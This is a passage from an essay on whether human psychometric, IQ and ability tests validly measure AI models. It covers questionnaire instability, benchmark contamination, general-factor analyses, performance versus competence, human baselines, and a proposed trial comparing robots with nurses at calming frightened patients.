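*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. If the questionnaires work for models, a model with a high sexism score should write more sexist reference letters, and one with a high racism score should recommend worse neighbourhoods to Black users. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative.

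In an earlier version of the study, with 13 models, Jung and colleagues (2025) found that most models were about as consistent as people when answering reworded items. Reversing the order of the answer options hardly affects people, but it left one model's answers unchanged on only 19 per cent of the sexism items. The questionnaires still correlated with each other as theory predicts. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence that either test measures the intended trait, because both may pick up the same habit of answering. Correlations across 17 models are imprecise, especially when several models come from the same family, but the results do not support using these questionnaires to predict a model's behaviour.

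Other signs of instability are harder to interpret because people show similar ones. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models' questionnaire answers shifted between Chinese and English. In 2006, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues found that Spanish-English bilinguals also described their personalities somewhat differently in their two languages.

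These studies are a serious problem for claims about AI personality, but they are weaker evidence about ability tests. On a personality questionnaire, test-takers describe themselves, and no answer is right. Some statements, such as "I like to go to parties", hardly apply to a language model, and developers may have trained the model to describe itself in a certain way. On an ability test, test-takers have to perform tasks, and a habit such as always choosing the same answer seldom helps. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that strongly agrees with every item on a balanced questionnaire averages 3 out of 5, close to the human averages of 2.89 to 3.66. A model that always picks option B on a mathematics test scores about the same as someone who guesses.

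### A simple program that passed IQ tests

A right answer doesn't reveal how the test-taker got it, as the 960-line program showed. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) explain that it searched each question for words such as "number" and "sequence" and then tried a few standard patterns. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, for example, it could work out that the numbers rise by three. It also used a list of about 25,000 words to find endings and beginnings that completed other words.

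The program averaged an IQ of 96 over twelve tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but as low as 59 elsewhere, and did worst on tests of language and general knowledge. Somebody retyped most of the questions in a form it could read. On questions it couldn't take, it got the average mark for guessing, which is a fifth of a mark for a picture question with five options.

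In people, skill at continuing number series is closely related to *g*, so a person who does it well will probably reason well about other things too. The same inference fails for the program because it had almost no other reasoning ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it also slightly outscored people on a test whose makers had calculated each item's difficulty from the length of the shortest program that could generate the series. So even a precise definition of difficulty didn't guarantee that the test measured general reasoning in a machine.

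Unlike the 2003 program, today's language models were not given a rule for each type of question, and they can do much more than IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that a more varied battery would also have exposed the 2003 program's limits, but they warn against choosing items *because* machines fail them. That would produce a kind of CAPTCHA, the puzzle with distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such puzzles separate people from current machines, but people can read distorted letters almost without thinking, and designers have to replace the puzzles as machines improve. A battery made this way would always find a difference between people and machines, because its makers would have chosen items that produce one.

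### Contamination

Language models' training data include many tests and their answers. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to 40 of the 100 questions on a test, and that ability is the share of unfamiliar questions that a test-taker can solve. Then, on average:

person's score = 100 × ability

model's score = 40 + 60 × ability

A model with an ability of 0.5 scores 70, the same as a person with an ability of 0.7. Contamination has raised the model's intercept, which is the score at zero ability, from 0 to 40. It has also lowered the loading, which is the number of points gained per unit of ability, from 100 to 60, because more ability doesn't help with questions the model has already memorised.

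A test can lose its value even if no answers leak. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that once developers aim for a high score on a benchmark, it may start to measure familiarity with its format. The same happens when schools coach pupils for an exam, which is one reason test publishers try to keep their items secret.

The best remedy for contamination is to write new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems to match a public benchmark of school mathematics. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems than on the public ones, while the best models of the time did about as well on both. Contamination therefore affects some scores much more than others, and it can't explain how models have settled open mathematical conjectures.

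Sühr and colleagues note that when researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new questions, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less helpful for comparing a model with a person, because that comparison also depends on the scores themselves.

### A general factor in AI systems

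If models that do well on one test also do well on others, a score on one test gives some indication of how a model will do on other tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. A single dimension accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between these models, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical human data.

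Part of that figure reflects progress, since later models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77 per cent. Krakauer also cites a study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who put the share at 66 per cent. So there seems to be a strong general factor among models.

The "fall" in the title is less certain. The general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released in the year to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released in the next six months. With so few models, a single unusual one could explain much of the drop.

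Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills against others, because removing the general factor leaves mostly negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. But the method itself would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the general factor, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

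The general factor among models may have a very different cause from *g* in people. Models differ greatly in size and training computation, which could raise or lower all their scores together. Sühr and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may jointly measure little more than these differences. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what they found "achievement", which resembles crystallised ability more than fluid ability. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that researchers who look for *g* in machines often assume that it is a real cause of people's performance, although psychologists still dispute this.

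A general factor in both people and models doesn't establish measurement invariance either. To test for it, researchers would have to give the same ability tests to many people and many models and compare the loadings and intercepts. Neither Krakauer's analysis nor the questionnaire studies did this for a set of ability tests.

### The case against human tests

The position paper by Sühr and colleagues concludes that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. It compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number although the robot has no pulse. The argument doesn't require machines to lack intelligence:

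1. A score measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.
2. Psychologists have spent decades collecting evidence of this link, but only for people.
3. Machines differ from people in ways that could break the link, and where researchers have checked, it was different.
4. So until somebody establishes the link for machines, their scores on human tests don't measure human abilities.

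There is a strong argument against inferring from a test score that a machine has a particular human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, tested whether AI systems have the same narrow CHC abilities as people. Psychologists identified those abilities from correlations among people's scores, so inferring them in machines requires showing that scores on the same tasks also correlate among machines, and for the same reasons.

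The argument applies equally to low scores. GPT-4 did badly at recognising a faux pas because it avoided committing to an answer, although it could make the inference. In the equation, its intercept was too low. Someone who dismisses machines' high scores on human tests therefore can't use their low scores as proof that people have an ability machines lack.

The premise about broken links has less support for ability tests, because most direct checks have used questionnaires. The argument also matters less when the test is the task that people care about. A model that correctly translates 100 letters it has never seen can translate letters of that kind, whatever ability it uses. Invariance matters when somebody concludes from this that the model understands language as a person does, or that it would also be good at calming the person who wrote the letter.

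Sühr and colleagues want researchers to build tests around traits that matter in AI systems. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who work for an AI company, similarly propose keeping psychologists' methods but measuring traits such as how easily a confident user can sway a model, without assuming that the model has a humanlike mind. Such tests could be very useful for choosing and supervising machines, but they can't show whether machines match people unless people take them too.

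Defenders of human tests can reply that a score is useful if it predicts performance, whatever it measures. A hospital could give ten chatbots a nursing exam and count the mistakes each one makes when answering patients' questions. If the chatbots with higher marks made fewer mistakes, the exam would help the hospital choose its next chatbot. Sühr and colleagues accept much of this argument, since they think benchmarks are valuable for ranking models.

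Evidence for such predictions has to come from machines. The questionnaires that Jung and colleagues studied failed this test. Krakauer's results are more encouraging for ability tests, but they show only that benchmark scores correlate with one another. Some researchers now build ability profiles to predict how a model will do on new tasks.

An exam's ability to predict mistakes is less useful for comparing a machine with a person. Suppose that nurses who score 80 on the exam make two mistakes per hundred questions from patients, while chatbots with the same score make six. The exam could predict mistakes well within each group, but the hospital would need separate rules for nurses and chatbots to estimate mistakes from scores. To find these rules, it would have to watch both groups answer patients, and it could then compare their mistakes directly, without the exam.

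## Tests that could reveal a difference

A hospital that observes nurses and chatbots answering the same patients can compare them without converting one group's exam marks into the other's. It still has to decide what the result would prove, because people who think machines will never match the nurses and people who think they soon will can both accept the same count of mistakes.

### "Not yet" and "never"

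One success is enough to refute the claim that artificial agents can never match a human ability, but only if the success depends on that ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of a horse called Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 1904 a German commission concluded that Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small, involuntary signs that it was time to stop tapping, so his correct answers did not prove that he could add.

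Repeated failure does not prove that a robot cannot do a task. Suppose a robot drops the cup in all of 100 attempts. Its true success rate could still be 3 per cent, because a robot with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The failures are also evidence only about that robot, not about one with better fingers or more practice.

Failures by artificial agents start to support a limit when the gap with humans persists despite changes to the data, scale and design, and when somebody can explain why. Inventors failed for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, but their failures alone didn't show that one was impossible. Conservation of energy explains why they failed, and it also rules out perpetual motion machines that nobody has tried to build yet.

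Deciding whether two shapes are the same is a simple visual task, but it shows how easily people can think they have met both conditions. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an experiment with nine convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but they did little or no better than chance at telling same from different. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Even ducklings can learn the distinction. The experimenters attributed the failure to the networks' design, in which information flowed in one direction only and nothing divided an image into objects. Firestone, a psychologist, concluded that the difference was probably deep, though only for networks of this sort.

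The gap later closed. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback within the network might not be necessary. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that some transformers, the design behind most language models, were nearly perfectly accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) then reported success with convolutional networks themselves, after training that gave them practice at learning new tasks. The original nine networks shared a basic design and training method, so their failures were weaker evidence than they seemed. The explanation identified something the failing networks lacked but did not establish that success required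 it.

### Fair comparisons

Firestone focuses on the difference between performance, what a person or machine does on a test, and competence, the ability behind it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. A fair test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never learned the grammar.

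Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an experiment in which an apparent difference shrank:

- *Give machines human limits.* Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, invisible to people, can make a network label it a dog. When the network had to look through a model of the human retina, only changes that looked doglike to people still fooled it.
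- *Give people a machine's limits.* Networks confidently labelled some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which seemed bizarre. But these networks had to pick from a fixed list. People who had to pick from such a list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- *Fit the task to each.* People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch reaches a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

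Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers usually apply Firestone's distinction in only one direction. These researchers look for tricks behind a model's successes but take its failures at face value, although a failure may have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested.

People often outperform models on a test because they received better instructions. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen then traced the human lead to preparation, since the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

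How a test is presented can matter even more. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. They gave o3 the same puzzles as pictures and as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

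| Solver | Form of the puzzle | Correct grids |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pictures | 73% |
| o3 | Numbers | 77% |
| o3 | Pictures | 6% |
| o3, able to write and run code | Pictures | 29% |

Testing only with pictures would have shown a very large human advantage, while testing only with numbers would have shown a slight machine advantage. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, which is a real weakness, but in visual perception rather than reasoning.

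Low motivation can make a test show a false difference or hide a real one. An animal may ignore the mark on its body in a mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark. People paid a flat fee for a dull online study may rush, which lowers the human baseline and can hide a gap. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. A long session may therefore make a machine look better than a person who would have beaten it in the first ten minutes.

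A model also needs room to reason before it answers, as the difference between immediate and reasoned answers in Ackerman's game showed. A student who can do long division on paper but not in their head still knows how to divide. The same allowance would be wrong in a test of conversation, though, because a reply that takes a minute is too slow.

This kind of defence can go too far, because a determined defender can find an excuse for any failure. An excuse shouldn't count for much unless researchers can test it by removing the supposed obstacle. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet in a shuffled order. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which models of that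 time did poorly, and that counting isn't part of reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible, but people had to keep track of positions too, and managed it. Researchers can settle the dispute by giving the model a tool that counts and seeing whether the gap disappears.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a machine's success just because it works differently from a person. They argue that a network can add even if its method is unfamiliar, provided the method works for numbers the network has not encountered. A huge table of memorised sums would not qualify. This standard is sensible because researchers can test whether a machine "really" adds by giving it new sums.

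### Mitchell's six principles

Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to test minds that can't explain themselves. In 2026 Mitchell published six principles in the journal AI Magazine that adapt their habits to AI:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
- Doubt your hypothesis, and run control experiments for other explanations.
- Vary the test items to see whether the ability carries over.
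- Find out how the system gets its answers.
- Separate performance from competence.
- Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint you.

Mitchell illustrates the advice about controls with a dispute over whether babies prefer those who help others. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the babies then mostly reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the puppet had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original team replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Few claims about what machines can or can't do have received similar scrutiny.

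The coloured grids show why it is useful to find out how a system gets its answers. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues had people and models state the rule as well as produce the grid. In one puzzle the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. Because the numbers were arbitrary, this rule fitted the examples only by accident, and it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. Mitchell reports that when people got a grid right they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models.

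Beger and colleagues acknowledge that an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. Claude Sonnet 4 solved another puzzle by counting how often each colour appeared, when the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Researchers would need further puzzles in which the two rules gave different answers to show that this mattered. When given pictures, models sometimes did the opposite, stating the right rule but drawing the wrong grid. These models are from 2025 and their percentages are out of date, but the method would work just as well on their successors.

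### Human baselines

Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress towards general AI is the fullest plan for comparing machines with people directly. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The protocol has three stages:

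1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, some of them easy for people. The tasks should be unpublished, and an outside body should check them.
2. Give a large, representative sample of adults the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. These adults should have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

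The list includes control of a body or a robot, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out, but it mentions touch and smell only briefly. The rule about tools is important because if a chatbot can search the web during a history quiz, its score measures searching. The people it is compared with should then be able to search too.

Scoring a machine by the percentage of people it outperforms works well for tasks that nearly everyone can do. Such tasks can't rank people, but a machine that fails one falls into the bottom 1 per cent. However, the percentage doesn't show how far the machine is behind people. If 990 people out of 1,000 get full marks, a machine that loses a single mark out of 50 also lands in the bottom 1 per cent, so researchers should publish the marks as well.

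A system that beat the median person on every faculty would also be far from average. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5, about one in eleven would be. Most people are below the median on at least one faculty, so a machine could fall short of this standard and still have as balanced a profile as many people in the sample.

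Burnell and colleagues measure what a system achieves and leave open how it does so. They recommend reporting uncertainty from poorly designed tasks, from tasks that don't isolate the intended faculty, and from random variation between runs. This is good practice but won't establish measurement invariance, so a machine's percentage on "social cognition" may not predict what the same percentage would predict in a person.

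Anyone who wants to know whether machines can match people has to compare them with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* in which researchers object to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. Their objection may still be right as advice on what to build.

### Scales of difficulty

Comparing a machine with a human baseline can show that the machine fails without showing why. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, published in Nature in April 2026, presents a method called ADeLe that starts with what each task demands. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), ADeLe rates every task on 18 dimensions, such as how much reasoning or attention it requires and how unusual it is.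 After a model has attempted enough rated tasks, researchers can see how quickly its success falls as each demand rises.

Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of tasks that need level 2 reasoning, 50 per cent at level 3 and 10 per cent at level 4. Its reasoning ability is about 3, the level at which it succeeds half the time. If its ability in medical knowledge is only 2, it will probably fail a new task that needs level 2 reasoning and level 4 medical knowledge, and its ability profile identifies knowledge as the likely reason. Zhou and colleagues report that such profiles accurately predict success and failure on unfamiliar tasks. They also found that many benchmarks test abilities other than those their makers intended.

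A scale with written definitions makes some arguments about AI easier to resolve because it lets people see what they disagree about. Zhou and colleagues think that researchers who say models can reason and researchers who say they can't are both partly right, because their tests require different levels of reasoning. The two groups may also mean different things by "reasoning". Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where experts showed how far they agreed with statements about AI, and there was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" in AI is.

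It also gives "never" a more precise meaning. An ability level that rises from one generation of models to the next would indicate a current gap, while a level that no generation gets past would indicate a limit. But the 18 dimensions cover tasks for language models, so they don't measure physical skills such as carrying tea without spilling it. People defined the levels and language models use those definitions to rate the tasks, so the ratings may not predict which tasks are hard for a particular machine. The 2021 OECD chapter on human tests noted that a program might correctly explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but fail when asked whether a watermelon can be folded.

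The OECD's own AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, cover more of the abilities in which people expect machines to fall short. They include nine scales, among them social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence, each with five levels, the highest of which is equivalent to human ability. Experts placed the AI systems of late 2024 mostly at levels 2 and 3. The scales are useful for describing progress to governments, but the ratings come from experts judging published evidence, not from giving people and machines the same test. They are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for determining whether a gap exists.

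### Measures of process

If a machine's results equal a person's, researchers can still compare how each produced them. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans From Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and three AI agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each agent completed the full set 50 times. In one task, players choose repeatedly between decks of cards with different risks. The result is how much they win, while the process includes how much they explore at the start and whether they stay with a deck after a win and leave it after a loss.

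The agents' results did not differ significantly from people's on 13 of the tasks. For each task, Rmus and colleagues then trained a program to tell people from agents, first using only the results and then using only the process. They measured its success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen person's behaviour as more human than a randomly chosen agent's. A program that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

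Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three agents score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of a person and an agent. The person scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. The averages that Rmus and colleagues found were:

| | 13 tasks with similar results | 17 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program sees only results | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Program sees only process | 0.88 | 0.87 |

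On the 13 tasks, the way agents worked usually identified them, while their results did so barely better than guessing. This is good evidence that agents and people can score equally while behaving very differently. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that would benefit from a reliable way to tell people from machines, so an independent replication would be valuable.

"Similar" also needs care, because finding no significant difference doesn't prove equality. With samples of this size, a test would miss a true difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation roughly half the time. The typical difference on the 13 tasks was much smaller (0.08 standard deviations), which is reassuring for most of them. But Rmus and colleagues didn't decide in advance how small a difference had to be to count as similar.

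Another difficulty is that the interface may cause some of the difference in process. The agents received a screenshot and sent back an instruction, such as a set of coordinates, which software turned into a click. A person's clicks scatter around a target because hands are imprecise, but an agent's clicks need not. Rmus and colleagues themselves think the agents did badly on tasks with moving images because they were given still screenshots. Firestone's advice would be to have people send coordinates too and see how much of the difference remains.

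Training on human choices narrowed the gap. On three tasks that could be put into words, a separate program classified at most 20 per cent of the ordinary agents' runs as human, compared with 44 per cent of the runs by Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human decisions. Rmus and colleagues trained models on one of these tasks in two ways. The program classified an average of 42 and 66 per cent of their runs on that task as human, but only 17 and 20 per cent on a different task. The models had apparently learned how people behave in a particular game rather than how people make decisions in general.

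The agents did about as well as people on the 13 tasks, so none of this shows that they lacked an ability. A difference in process is more useful as a clue to where a machine might fail. For example, if an agent never leaves a deck after a loss, an experimenter could make a good deck turn bad halfway through and see whether the agent's winnings collapse when people's don't.

### A test of calming a frightened stranger

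Calming a distressed stranger in person draws on a combination of bodily, emotional and social skills, and many people think no machine will ever do it well. Testing this requires a falsifiable claim. One such claim about performance might be that no robot working alone can, within ten minutes, calm adults frightened before an operation, whom it has never met, as well as ward nurses can under the same conditions.

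The comparison group should be ordinary ward nurses, say 25 of them from several hospitals. The best nurse in the country would answer a different question, and a single nurse might be having a bad week. Researchers would assign 1,000 willing patients at random to four groups of 250:

- A nurse sits with the patient.
- A robot sits with the patient and works alone.
- The same robot sits with the patient, but a nurse in another room controls it and speaks through it.
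- The patient waits as usual.

The trial needs the waiting group because fear often fades by itself. Without that group, the robot could seem to match the nurse even if neither had helped. Having a nurse control the robot in one group separates the effect of the robot's judgement from that of its body, as in the experiments with remote operators. Patients in both robot groups would hear beforehand that either a person or a program might be in control. The nurses and the robot would get the same notes about each patient, and engineers could not change the robot once the trial began. A nurse would stand by in every group, and any rescue would count as a failure.

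As the main measure, patients could rate their fear from 0 to 100 before and after the ten minutes. They would rate it again the next day, because comforters who never say anything unwelcome tend to do well on immediate ratings. They would also say what had frightened them, so researchers could check whether the nurse or robot had worked it out. The researchers should also count the patients who became more frightened, because average fear can fall even if a few patients get much worse.

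Suppose earlier work shows that nurses reduce fear by 15 points more than waiting does. Patients and doctors might agree that a robot no more than 5 points behind the nurses is close enough. That figure is the equivalence margin, and they have to choose it before seeing any results. If individual changes in fear have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two groups of *n* patients is

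difference ± 1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

which is 3.5 points either way for groups of 250. It would be a little wider in practice, because patients who see the same nurse have something in common. Here are four possible results:

| Robot's effect minus nurses' effect | Patients in each group | Interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 250 | −4.5 to 2.5 | The robot matches the nurses |
| −4 | 250 | −7.5 to −0.5 | The robot is worse, but perhaps within the margin |
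| −10 | 250 | −13.5 to −6.5 | The robot falls short |
| −1 | 25 | −12.1 to 10.1 | The trial was too small to tell |

The top and bottom rows have the same average difference, and it is not statistically significant in either. Only the larger trial rules out a shortfall of more than 5 points.

A result like the one in the top row would refute the claim that no robot can do this, as long as the nurses clearly did better than waiting and another hospital got the same result. A critic could still say that the patients had missed out on something, but that would be a participation claim. A shortfall of 10 points would refute the claim that this robot already matches nurses. The remotely controlled robot would then help locate the problem. If patients calmed down when a nurse controlled it, the problem was the software. If they didn't, the cause might be the robot's body or a dislike of being comforted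 through a machine.

The view that robots will eventually match nurses is harder to refute, so its defenders should commit to a prediction. They might predict that the shortfall will at least halve once engineers have ten times as many recordings of bedside conversations. If the shortfall stayed at 10 points through several such increases and several new designs, while nurses working through the same cameras and microphones kept succeeding, a lack of data would no longer plausibly explain it.

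Even then, a limit would need an explanation. Frightened people may calm down only if they believe they are with somebody who could also be frightened. Researchers could test this by telling half of each robot group that a person was controlling the robot and the other half that a program was. The patients would have agreed in advance that they might be misled. If they calmed down whenever they believed a person was in control, even when a program was, the robot would have had the skill.
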